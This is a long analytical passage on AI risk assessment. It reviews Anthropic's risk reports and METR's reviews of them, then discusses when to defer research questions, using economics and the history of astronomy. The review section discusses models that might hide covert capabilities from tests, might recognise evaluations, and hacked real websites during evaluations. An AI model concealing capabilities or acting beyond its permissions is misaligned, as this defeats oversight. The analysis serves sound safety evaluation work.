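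Claim 6 is weaker still, because it concerns cases in which pervasive misalignment exists and Anthropic has not found it. In the example, after one clean round, half of the remaining probability of misalignment comes from models with strong covert capabilities, even though the assessor began 90% confident that the model had none. The chance of preventing harm is therefore lower in these cases than in general. Mowshowitz rejects Claim 6 on similar grounds, arguing that a company is unlikely to have mitigated a problem it failed to detect. Anthropic says only that mitigation is "somewhat likely", and relies mainly on the misalignment not occurring.

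Claim 1 is based partly on the models' poor results on tests of covert capabilities. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might not reveal them in a test. Anthropic lists this possibility first among its limitations. The others are that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment might be more harmful and harder to find than it expects. All four are defeaters in the sense used in safety cases. For instance, if models change suddenly with scale, experience with earlier models is less informative about new ones, which weakens Claim 3.

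Claim 5 also depends partly on an argument whose steps must all be true. For many of the threats, Anthropic argues that a model would have to misbehave repeatedly to cause a catastrophe, that some attempts would happen where the company could observe them, that it would notice at least one, and that it could then prevent the harm. Mowshowitz questions whether Anthropic would notice, because its models had hacked real websites during evaluations and the company found out only when it reviewed its records after similar events at OpenAI.

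He also disputes Claim 7. Anthropic's staff chose the eight pathways and then worked out how to deal with each, so success on those eight is weak evidence about threats they have not thought of. He compares this to judging a system on the examples used to build it. Anthropic defends the list as the pathways it could think of after a careful search. That is a reasonable basis for choosing what to work on, but a less reasonable one for concluding that the remaining risk is low.

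### How long a conclusion based on limited capabilities lasts

METR reviewed the August argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

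Anthropic and its reviewers therefore gave the same rating for partly different reasons. If alignment training kept the risk low, a company that trained its next model the same way would have some reason to expect the same result. If limited capabilities kept it low, the case for low risk weakens with each more capable model, even if nothing else changes.

Suppose models would have to become eight times as capable, on some measure, before they could cause a catastrophe. If capability doubles every four months, that will take three doublings, or 12 months. If it doubles every two months, it will take six. If the measurements also understate current capability by half, only two doublings remain, which will take four months. The conclusion of a review published three months after the period it covers would then hold for only one month after publication.

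The delay in this example is realistic. Jurkovic and colleagues published on 20 October, just over three months after the report's coverage ended, and by then Anthropic had released newer models, including Opus 5.5. The other two worries are realistic too. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. An assessor can't turn the example into a forecast, because nobody knows how capable a model would have to be to cause a catastrophe. But a conclusion of this kind should come with a date or a capability level at which someone will reconsider it.

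### Two reviews of automated research

Anthropic's reports also cover the risk that AI will automate research and development. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May, found that the report did not adequately support this claim.

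Much of the dispute was about an internal survey on the model's use. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to surveys like this. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. This evidence became available only after Anthropic had released the model, so it could not have informed the release decision.

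METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might substantially speed up AI research before it could fully automate that research. By November, this was central to the disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

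Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a company crosses the threshold in Anthropic's policy when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a financial filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

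*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The range extends well below and above two, so the evidence can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, and the choice of baseline could change the answer. The exact speed matters much more for that question than for whether the July models could cause a catastrophe, which is why METR could agree with Anthropic about the risk and still doubt its conclusion about the threshold.

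Anthropic had also redefined the threshold since its previous report. Mowshowitz finds the new wording acceptable but harder to interpret. He argues that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing should not count, because otherwise they will be tempted to explain crossings away. He accepts that some revisions are necessary, since a company that could never relax its rules would avoid making strict ones.

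### What METR could see and publish

The reviews differ greatly in how much evidence METR had and how much of it readers can check.

| Review | What METR saw | What Anthropic could change |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | The unredacted report, an internal review, checklist answers and other internal evidence | Anthropic checked the review for confidential information and changed nothing |
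| Misalignment, October 2026 | Only Anthropic's internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions |
| Automated research, November 2026 | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information |

The November review had the best access, but readers can check little of what it relied on. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since faster progress elsewhere could increase the risk, but withholding the information also serves Anthropic's commercial interest. METR could still state its main conclusions freely. It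 had considered the much smaller redactions in the pilot report reasonable.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to hold it to account, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

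METR's criticisms are evidence that it does not simply approve what Anthropic writes. It called a section of one report inadequate and prompted a correction to another. But in the pilot and in all three reviews of the 2026 sections on misalignment and automated research, it agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk. Low risk would explain this agreement, but so would reluctance on METR's part to contradict the company on the point that matters most.

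Readers could tell these explanations apart more easily if they could see the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can judge the investigators. She also thinks companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Claim 1 has this problem, because readers can't say what would falsify it without knowing what counts as a "strong" covert capability. METR made a similar complaint about the second general claim in 2025 and suggested that Anthropic specify how long a task would have to be before the model could no longer hide its reasoning.

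## When a question may be left open

In 2026 Anthropic kept using its most capable models although it could not rule out covert capabilities that its tests had missed. A more cautious company might have waited until it knew, and only that company could still choose freely once the answer came. People use the word "defer" for both policies, but confusing them is dangerous because deciding before the question is answered may remove options that waiting would usually keep open.

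### The value of waiting

Suppose a company is considering a step it can't undo, such as publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The step will turn out to be worth either 10 or −8, with even odds. Acting now has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1, which is better than never acting. If the company could instead learn the outcome within a year, and the delay would shrink the gain or loss by a tenth, it could wait and act only if the step would bring a gain. Waiting would then have an expected value of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.5.

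Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with even odds. At an interest rate of 10%, a firm that builds today can expect a profit of $300. A firm that waits a year, and builds only if the price rises, can expect $386 in today's money, even though it loses the first year's sale. Business schools usually teach firms to invest whenever the expected returns exceed the cost. A firm following this rule would build at once, because the rule ignores the value of being able to wait. If the factory cost less than $642, however, building at once would be right, because the lost sale would matter more than the chance to avoid a mistake.

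Economists had already studied this problem for land. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, considered irreversible decisions such as developing a wilderness. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) compares that work with Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 account of business investment and finds the same formula in both.

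The value of keeping a choice open is calculated as the expected value of perfect information. Waiting therefore has value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and can still act on it. A company that delays for a year without studying its model ends up with a payoff of 0.9 instead of 1.

Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that the two traditions measure slightly different things. The environmental economists measure the value of learning to someone who waits, which in the example is 4.5 − 0.9 = 3.6. Dixit and Pindyck measure the net value of waiting, which is 4.5 − 1 = 3.5. Their figure is 0.1 lower because it includes the loss from delay.

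The case for waiting is clearest when the choice is all or nothing. If a firm can also choose how much to invest, the prospect of learning more does not always favour investing less now. Economists disagree about how common these exceptions are. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that they are special cases and probably unimportant in practice.

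Waiting can also close off options. If a company keeps using a model but postpones installing a system to monitor it, any harm the model does in the meantime may be permanent. Pindyck mentions firms that can't wait because a patent is about to expire or because a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. AI companies can make a similar argument about their rivals, but it has to be strong, because in the first example waiting is better unless a year's delay would reduce the company's gain by more than 80%.

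A company can sometimes act first and correct a mistake later. Suppose it can undo the step after a year, which brings the loss from a mistake below 8. Acting now is then better than waiting if that loss is less than 1. The company also has to notice the mistake. If the loss is 0.5 when the company catches the mistake and 8 when it does not, acting first is better only if the company would catch more than about 93% of mistakes.

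### Conditions for deferring a question

Four conditions bear on whether a team can safely leave a question open while it gets on with its work:

1. No decision that the team will take before it has the answer turns on that answer.
2. If the team guesses wrong in the meantime, it can detect the error and reverse it.
3. The answer will become cheaper to get.
4. Enough lead time remains to get the answer before a decision needs it.

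A team can defer a question without meeting all four conditions. It always needs enough lead time to answer the question later, because otherwise it will be relying on a guess permanently. It also needs either to have no decision that depends on the answer before then, or to have a reliable way to correct a wrong guess. A falling cost doesn't make deferral any safer, but it is a good reason to do the work next year instead of this year, as is having a more valuable question for the staff to work on.

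Earlier decisions are easy to miss because they can look administrative. The example team might put off asking whether people can judge the parts of a hard task more reliably than the whole, since it won't start the slow method until the autumn. But if it signs year-long contracts in the spring with 40 experts to judge those parts, the decision to sign depends on the answer. To find such decisions, the team can go through its budget and calendar and ask which commitments it would drop if its guess were wrong.

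In one case from toxicology, a wrong guess could go undetected. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats dosed for two years with dioxin, a pollutant. Rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more liver tumours than undosed rats. A regulator might treat that dose as safe and plan to reconsider if a similar study found more tumours. But the philosopher Heather Douglas points out in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that a study with 50 rats at each dose can't detect a one-percentage-point rise in cancer. There is about a 60% chance that such a rise would produce no extra tumours among 50 rats. In a large human population it would cause many cancers, and tightening the rule later would not undo them.

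Questions often become easier to answer as tools improve, and AI systems may take over some of the research. Other questions become harder to answer with time. A team that wants to know when a model acquired a bad habit can compare copies saved at different stages of training, but if it has deleted them to free up storage, it will have to train the model again. Some questions also get harder as models improve, which METR found when it measured the abilities most relevant to AI research.

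A study can take too long to inform a decision. Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a two-year cancer study with 200 rats. A regulator that has to set a limit within 18 months couldn't get results from such a study in time, whatever its budget.

### The latest start date

To find out how long it can defer a question, a team works backwards from the decision:

latest start = decision date − time needed to act on the answer − lead time

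Suppose the example team has to choose its training method by 1 December 2027 and needs a month to act on the test result. It expects to spend three months writing the tasks, two recruiting judges, one running the test and one analysing the results. It should allow another two months to repeat the test with new judges, because a single failure could be the judges' fault. The lead time is then nine months, and the latest start date is 1 February 2027. Without the repeat, the team could start on 1 April, but if the model failed, it would have no time to find out why.

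With more staff, the team could recruit judges while it writes the tasks, which would save two months, but it would still have to wait for the results before analysing them.

The decision date is often uncertain too. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that there is too little evidence to say when AI will have transformative effects, and that people should plan with that uncertainty in mind. Suppose the team may have to choose in 12, 18 or 24 months, with equal probability, and needs ten months to run the test and act on the result. To be sure of finishing in time, it must start within two months. If it plans for the average date and starts in month 8, it has a one-in-three chance of being too late.

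The test was worth 24.4 to the team and cost 10, for a net benefit of 14.4. Starting in month 8 carries a one-in-three chance of being late, which reduces the test's expected value to about 16.3. Waiting is therefore better only if the cost has fallen below about 1.9 by then, so halving it would not be enough.

### Ord on the timing of labour

The philosopher Toby Ord considered a larger version of this problem in his 2014 paper *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He asked when people should do different kinds of work on existential risks, which are risks that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term potential.

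Ord's main reason for delay is nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer might learn that a different risk mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

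Other work is worth more if people do it early. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, correcting its course sooner saves more effort. Skills last for years, and an hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord also considers serial depth, the number of stages that people have to complete one after another. Some research, like building a skyscraper, has many such stages, so a large group of researchers who join at the last minute may achieve little. Ord was least sure about this factor, because the business examples he knew of took a couple of years at most.

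Ord recommended putting more effort into direction and growth over the next decade and leaving more of the research on specific risks for later. His advice assumed that human-level AI was a long way off. In the survey he cited, the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median among leading AI researchers was 2050. Google DeepMind's researchers now find it plausible that very powerful systems will exist by 2030. On that timeline, Ord's reasoning favours research on specific risks now, because researchers can see more clearly what they are dealing with, new recruits have less time to become useful, and a two-year sequence of experiments could take up much of the remaining time.

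Even in 2014, Ord made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or which part of it to work on. The example team should likewise hesitate to defer a question whose answer would determine what else it studies.

### Recording a deferral

A team that defers a question needs a written record of it, or the question may be forgotten. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes that safety researchers keep a register of their assumptions and known unknowns, and state what would falsify a claim and what should prompt them to update it. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations substantively. But in a separate audit of eight papers, scores for structured records of uncertainty were close to zero. Both samples are small, but they suggest that researchers admit what they don't know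 without saying when to revisit it.

Navaie also wants researchers who withhold dangerous material to set a date or condition for reconsidering, and to name the people who approved the decision. The same rules would suit a deferred question. For example, the team might record its question about long reasoning like this:

| Entry | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Question | Could long reasoning while the model is in use change its goals? |
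| Provisional assumption | Not on tasks of up to eight hours |
| Reason for deferring | The company allows no longer tasks, and the next model will be easier to study |
| Signpost | The model reaches a set score on a test of learning new skills during a task |
| Response | Keep the eight-hour limit and start the study |
| Owner | A named researcher, with a named deputy who takes over if the researcher leaves |
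| Latest start date | Ten months before the company plans to lift the limit |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, even if the signpost has not appeared |

The signpost has to appear early enough for the team to finish its study. If the study takes ten months and the relevant ability doubles every four months, the ability will double two and a half times before the team has an answer. The team should therefore set the signpost at no more than about 18% of the level at which the assumption becomes dangerous. If the ability doubles every two months, the figure falls to about 3%. A test may not measure such a low level reliably, in which case the team should start the study without waiting for the signpost.

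### How much evidence resolves a question

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that deciding how much evidence is enough to resolve a question requires a value judgement. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists who accept one must judge that the remaining chance of error is small enough. How small it has to be depends on how bad the error would be. People should want far more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

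Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities and leave others to accept or reject hypotheses. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for pet monkeys but not for children. A scientist who simply declares the batch safe or unsafe may give the wrong verdict for either the doctor or the vet, whereas a probability lets each of them decide.

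After a passed test, the probability that good behaviour carries over is about 0.92. The example team prefers the fast method at any probability above 0.73, so for its purposes the question is resolved. A company that would lose 2,000 from a failure instead of 200 would need a probability of about 0.96, so for that company the question is still open. Both can use the 0.92 figure, but a report that stated only that good behaviour carries over would mislead the second company.

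Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that scientists who report a probability have accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct, and that accepting it is also a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that they need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

Douglas objects, more practically, that scientists have to make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver from the Dow study in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. Seven pathologists did the 1990 review at the paper industry's request, and when they could not agree on how to classify some of the growths, they settled those cases by majority vote. Maine then relaxed its regulation. Pathologists who treat every doubtful growth as harmless will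 raise fewer false alarms but miss more cancers, and a regulator who sees only the final count can't correct for that choice.

A team can partly deal with this by reporting more than one figure. If judges find 6 of a model's 100 answers clearly dishonest and another 10 doubtful, it can report both 6% and 16%, and readers can check whether the difference affects their decision. But the team can't leave every choice to its readers. It has to decide how many tasks to use before it has results, and that number affects how likely the team is to miss a problem. Rudner's argument still holds for choices like this, because the team has to weigh one kind of mistake against the other.

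Navaie argues that safety claims need stricter evidence than ordinary claims in machine learning. Most machine-learning researchers try to show that a system can do something and does it well on average. Safety researchers have to show that a system will not do something, even in the worst case and even if it behaves differently when tested. A 99.9% success rate would be excellent in most of machine learning, but the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe.

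Navaie wants the standard of evidence to rise with the severity and irreversibility of the possible failures. For exploratory work, researchers mainly need to label conjectures and track uncertainties. If a result will steer a research agenda, they should also plan the analysis in advance, report failures, and give others what they need to replicate the work. A claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk needs adversarial testing or independent replication as well, and a claim used to justify deployment must meet the whole code. Evidence that resolves a question for a research agenda could therefore leave it open for a deployment decision.

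This fits Rudner's argument, but Navaie is concerned mainly with wrongly accepting an unsafe method. Wrongly rejecting a safe one also does harm, just as false alarms about dioxin lead to needless regulation. Strict standards make sense when wrongly accepting a claim would do more harm than wrongly rejecting it. This is usually true when deciding on a release, but less often when choosing what to study next.

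Some questions are so demanding that no affordable number of ordinary tests would resolve them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much testers should learn from a set of tests in which a model does nothing harmful. Suppose the model gives harmful answers either at a rate p or, if a safety measure has worked, at half that rate. After n independent tests without a harmful answer, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by

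[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]<sup>n</sup>

Cutting the odds tenfold takes 458 clean tests if p is 1%, and about 4,600 if p is 0.1%. If p is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean tests can't halve the odds.

Tests that better distinguish unsafe models from safe ones can provide much more evidence. Suppose an attack succeeds nine times in ten against an unsafe model but once in ten against a safe one. A single failed attack provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary tests at a p of 0.1%. An attack that works equally well on both models would provide none, however often it succeeded.

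These figures hold only if the tests are independent. If a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves well throughout, testers may learn little more from thousands of clean results than from one. The tests also have to resemble real use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a developer who infers that a new model is safe because it matches the benchmark scores of versions that people have used safely for over a year. That inference is unreliable to the extent that the benchmarks miss conditions in which the new model will be used.

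A team can do Kaur's calculation before it decides to defer a question. If an answer would take more tests than the team could ever run, waiting for a larger budget won't help. The team then needs a different kind of evidence, or a plan that is safe whatever the answer is.

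## How sciences decide which problems to set aside

Unlike the example team, most scientists have no decision date to work backwards from. They may know for decades that a theory conflicts with some observation, and have to decide whether to stop and deal with it or carry on working. Philosophers of science have given rival accounts of when carrying on is rational. Two problems in nineteenth-century astronomy make a good test of these accounts, because astronomers took the same approach to both, and it worked for only one.

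### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed from the path that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. A few astronomers wondered whether gravity worked differently so far from the Sun. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England assumed that the theory was right and that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. Each calculated where that planet should be. In September 1846, Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory searched near the position Le Verrier had calculated and found Neptune on the first night, within a degree of it.

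In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. Its perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, slowly moves around the Sun, mostly because other planets pull on Mercury. By modern figures it moves about 574 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The known planets account for about 531 of those, and nobody could explain the other 43.

Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, a planet inside Mercury's orbit or a group of smaller bodies. When a country doctor reported seeing a planet cross the Sun, Le Verrier believed him. Astronomers named the planet Vulcan and searched for it for about half a century, especially during eclipses, when the Moon blocks the Sun's glare. Several people thought they had seen it, but it doesn't exist. In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, accounts for the 43 arcseconds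 without any extra matter.

### Peirce's economy of research

In a short note of 1879, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce treated the choice of problems as a matter of economics. He asked how to get the most valuable addition to knowledge from a fixed amount of money, time and energy. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, argues that the note may have been the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

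In modern notation, let xᵢ be the amount spent on question i, Bᵢ(xᵢ) the benefit from spending it, and C the whole budget. The aim is to make Σ Bᵢ(xᵢ) as large as possible while Σ xᵢ = C. If each question brings diminishing returns, the best division satisfies

Bᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ for every question that receives money

Bⱼ′(0) ≤ λ for every question that receives none

where B′ is the benefit of the next unit of spending and λ is the same number for all the questions. Researchers should therefore set a question aside if even the first unit of effort would do more good elsewhere. They should return to it when it becomes cheaper or more useful to study, or when the returns on their other questions have fallen to its level.

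Peirce called the ratio of marginal benefit to marginal cost a question's urgency. For measurements, he expressed ignorance as the probable error, r, and derived

urgency = (h/k) × r<sup>4</sup> ÷ √(a + r<sup>2</sup>)

Here h reflects how much harm comes from acting on an imprecise figure, k is the cost of observation, and a represents uncertainty from other sources. Doubling h or halving k doubles the urgency, but doubling the error multiplies it by 8 to 16. Scientists should therefore usually work on what they know least about and move on once they have a fairly good answer. Peirce thought existing laboratories should keep using the equipment and trained people they had, but new money should mainly open new fields.

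The later *Economy of Research* adds that researchers should do less work on each of two questions whose answers overlap, and more on complementary questions.

Peirce's marginal rule works well if researchers can estimate what the next unit of effort will bring, but with a small unexplained discrepancy they often can't. By this rule, the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit looks like a minor problem. It grows to about a fortieth of the Moon's apparent width in a hundred years, so explaining it would hardly have improved anyone's predictions. Peirce also noticed that the returns on research are uneven. He mentioned Lord Rayleigh's small correction to the density of nitrogen, which led to the discovery of argon.

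### Shelved anomalies and protected theories

Thomas Kuhn doubted that scientists could have a general rule for choosing which discrepancies to investigate. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he wrote that every paradigm, the framework a scientific community takes for granted, conflicts with some observations, which he called anomalies. A scientist who stopped to examine all of them would "seldom get significant work done".

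Scientists have often been right to be patient with results their theories couldn't yet explain. For sixty years after Newton first calculated the motion of the Moon's perigee, the point of its orbit closest to Earth, his theory seemed to predict only half the observed motion. Some people proposed changing the law of gravity, but in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that mathematicians had applied it wrongly. Newton's theory also gave the wrong speed for sound until experiments on heat, done for another purpose, unexpectedly resolved the problem.

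Kuhn describes several things that can make an anomaly pressing. It may challenge a fundamental assumption or obstruct an important practical use, as the failings of Ptolemy's astronomy did for calendars. New techniques can turn a minor annoyance into a serious problem, as they did with the weights of substances in eighteenth-century chemistry. An anomaly may also have gone unsolved for a long time. Mercury's orbit did, but it caused no crisis. In Kuhn's account, general relativity came out of a crisis that Mercury's orbit did not help cause.

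Kuhn also argues that scientists never reject a paradigm without accepting another. If they have no alternative and can't solve a problem, they may label it and leave it to a later generation with better tools. This fairly describes what astronomers did with Mercury, but it would have given them little guidance in 1859. Anomalies in the motions of the Moon and Mercury both lasted for decades, and only Mercury's needed a new theory of gravity.

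Imre Lakatos wanted a way to tell reasonable persistence from stubbornness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that he judged whole research programmes, meaning series of theories that share a hard core. The core of Newton's programme was his laws of motion and gravity. A protective belt of further assumptions, such as the number and masses of the planets, surrounds the core. When a prediction fails, researchers handle Duhem's problem by changing the belt and keeping the core.

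A programme also has a positive heuristic, a partly worked-out plan for improving the belt. Lakatos's main example is Newton, who began with a single planet orbiting a fixed Sun. He then let the Sun move, and only later dealt with planets pulling on one another. Newton knew that the early versions were false, so he had no reason to worry when they disagreed with observations. The plan set the order in which he took up problems, so he could defer observations that belonged to a later stage.

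Lakatos limits this protection to progressive programmes, in which each new version predicts something new and some of those predictions come true. He calls other programmes degenerating. Astronomers who accepted Copernicus's view that the Earth orbits the Sun waited almost three centuries, until 1838, to detect nearby stars shifting position as the Earth moves. Lakatos considers their patience reasonable, as he does that of the astronomers who kept Newton's theory despite the anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

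In *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos imagines how far such a defence could go. A planet deviates from its predicted path, so an astronomer proposes that an unseen planet is disturbing it. When nobody finds the second planet, the astronomer suggests that a cloud is hiding it. When a satellite finds no cloud, the astronomer suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. If there is no magnetic field either, the astronomer proposes another explanation or everyone forgets the problem. People will call the old observation a "crucial experiment" only if a new programme later explains the planet's motion.

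The search for Neptune was clearly progressive by the end of 1846. In 1859 the Vulcan hypothesis, like the Neptune hypothesis before Galle looked for the planet, kept the Newtonian core and predicted something new. Lakatos's test could distinguish the two only after astronomers had searched for both planets.

### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

Larry Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) gives problems different weights. A problem that no theory can solve counts little against any particular theory, because nobody knows which one ought to solve it. Once a rival solves it, it becomes an anomaly for the theories that can't. It then counts for more if the discrepancy is large or has resisted repeated attempts to remove it. On this view, Mercury's orbit was a weak objection to Newton's theory in 1900 and became a strong one after general relativity explained it in 1915, although the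 observations had hardly changed.

Laudan also distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, from pursuing it, which means spending effort developing and testing it (Duerr and Fischer 2025, *Rationally warranted promise*). A scientist can do either without the other. Laudan judged whether a theory was worth pursuing by how quickly it had recently been solving problems. Suppose an old theory has solved 100 problems but only one in the past ten years, while a new theory has solved ten, eight of them in the same period. A scientist could reasonably keep using the old theory while working on the new one.

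Duerr and Fischer object that a theory's rate of progress depends partly on how many people work on it. After a productive first decade, general relativity stagnated between about 1925 and 1955, when it was outside the mainstream of physics. By Laudan's test it was not worth pursuing then, but it flourished again when more physicists returned to it.

One account builds on Peirce's idea of weighing costs against benefits by estimating both from a theory's likely virtues. On this account, a theory is more worth pursuing if work on it seems likely to lead to accurate predictions, explain more, or connect separate phenomena. A simple or familiar theory takes less effort to investigate. The people judging these virtues should be scientifically competent and impartial, and should weigh them as they do in cases where the right answer seems clear.

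The approach does not produce a single score. Two competent people can weigh the same virtues differently and reach opposite conclusions, which Duerr and Fischer accept as rational disagreement. A team that used this approach would learn more about why its members disagree than about who is right. The philosophical work has also dealt almost entirely with theories, according to the European Philosophy of Science Association's *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments Across the Sciences*, and that gap matters to anyone choosing experiments.

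DiMarco and Khalifa (2022), in *Sins of inquiry*, instead ask when a research project is open to criticism. They treat research as a practice with norms for asking and answering questions, and a project can be criticised for breaking them. Duerr and Fischer reply that this doesn't tell researchers how to choose between projects that each have some faults.

Some research is attractive because any result would be informative. From the 1980s until 2012, physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether it found the Higgs boson or ruled it out. The search for the planet Vulcan was less attractive in this respect. A sighting would have settled whether Vulcan existed, but a failure to find it might only have meant that astronomers had missed it.

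### How questions enter and leave an agenda

The accounts so far concern which problem to work on. *On the Role of the Research Agenda in Epistemic Change* (Olsson and Westlund, 2006) instead examines what happens to a researcher's list of questions when their beliefs change. Formal models usually represent a person's epistemic state as a set of beliefs, K, and a ranking, E, of how reluctant the person would be to give up each one. Olsson and Westlund add a research agenda, A, making the state a triple, ⟨K, E, A⟩.

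They define a question as a list of possible answers. The person's beliefs imply that exactly one answer is true but don't yet rule any out. For example, the team might ask whether good behaviour carries over to all uncheckable tasks, some, or none.

When the team learns something, it deletes the answers that no longer fit. If a test shows that good behaviour carries over to at least some uncheckable tasks, it deletes "none" and two answers remain. When only one is left, the question is settled, but it stays on the agenda as a record, so the team can tell beliefs it has investigated from beliefs it merely picked up.

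A question returns to the agenda when someone gives up the belief that settled it. Olsson and Westlund's example is a person who believes a lottery is fair and then hears that the organiser's wife has won the top prize. Her win doesn't prove fraud, but someone who stops believing the lottery is fair because of it should put "fair or rigged?" back on the agenda.

Other questions lapse because they depend on a belief that researchers have abandoned. "Which goal did training give the model?" makes sense only if training gave it exactly one. A team that decides the model has no stable goal should drop the question without answering it.

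People may usually drop a question because they have lost interest in it. Olsson and Westlund make an exception when someone adds an assumption to save a theory from a failed prediction, because that person is then committed to looking for independent evidence of the assumption. So an astronomer could reasonably blame an unseen planet for Mercury's motion, provided that somebody then looked for the planet. Likewise, a safety team that explains away a bad test result as the judges' mistake should put the judges' reliability on its agenda.

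Olsson and Westlund acknowledge that the model cannot rank questions by priority, and that people can ask a question without knowing the possible answers. The second limitation matters for Mercury. An astronomer certain of Newton's theory could list a planet, a ring of small bodies or a cloud of dust as possible causes. The list would seem complete, but the true explanation could not appear on it until the astronomer was willing to question Newton. A team can partly guard against this by adding "none of these" to its lists of answers and saying what evidence would make it take that answer seriously.

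### Whether anyone could have told the cases apart

In 1859 probably nobody could have known that Mercury would turn out differently from Uranus. The same astronomer was using the same method that had succeeded thirteen years before. None of these accounts gives a good reason to have rejected Vulcan before looking for it.

The cases became easier to tell apart as the searches failed. Suppose that in 1860 an astronomer was 80% confident that Vulcan existed, and that each eclipse search had a 50% chance of finding it if it did. The astronomer's confidence should fall to 67% after one failed search, 33% after three and 11% after five. These figures are invented, and they assume that the searches were independent, which would be wrong if Vulcan were too faint for every telescope. But an astronomer could have decided in advance how many good searches would have to fail before Vulcan stopped being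 the leading explanation. This is the most useful thing that Lakatos's test adds, because applying it means checking whether the new assumption has had any success of its own.

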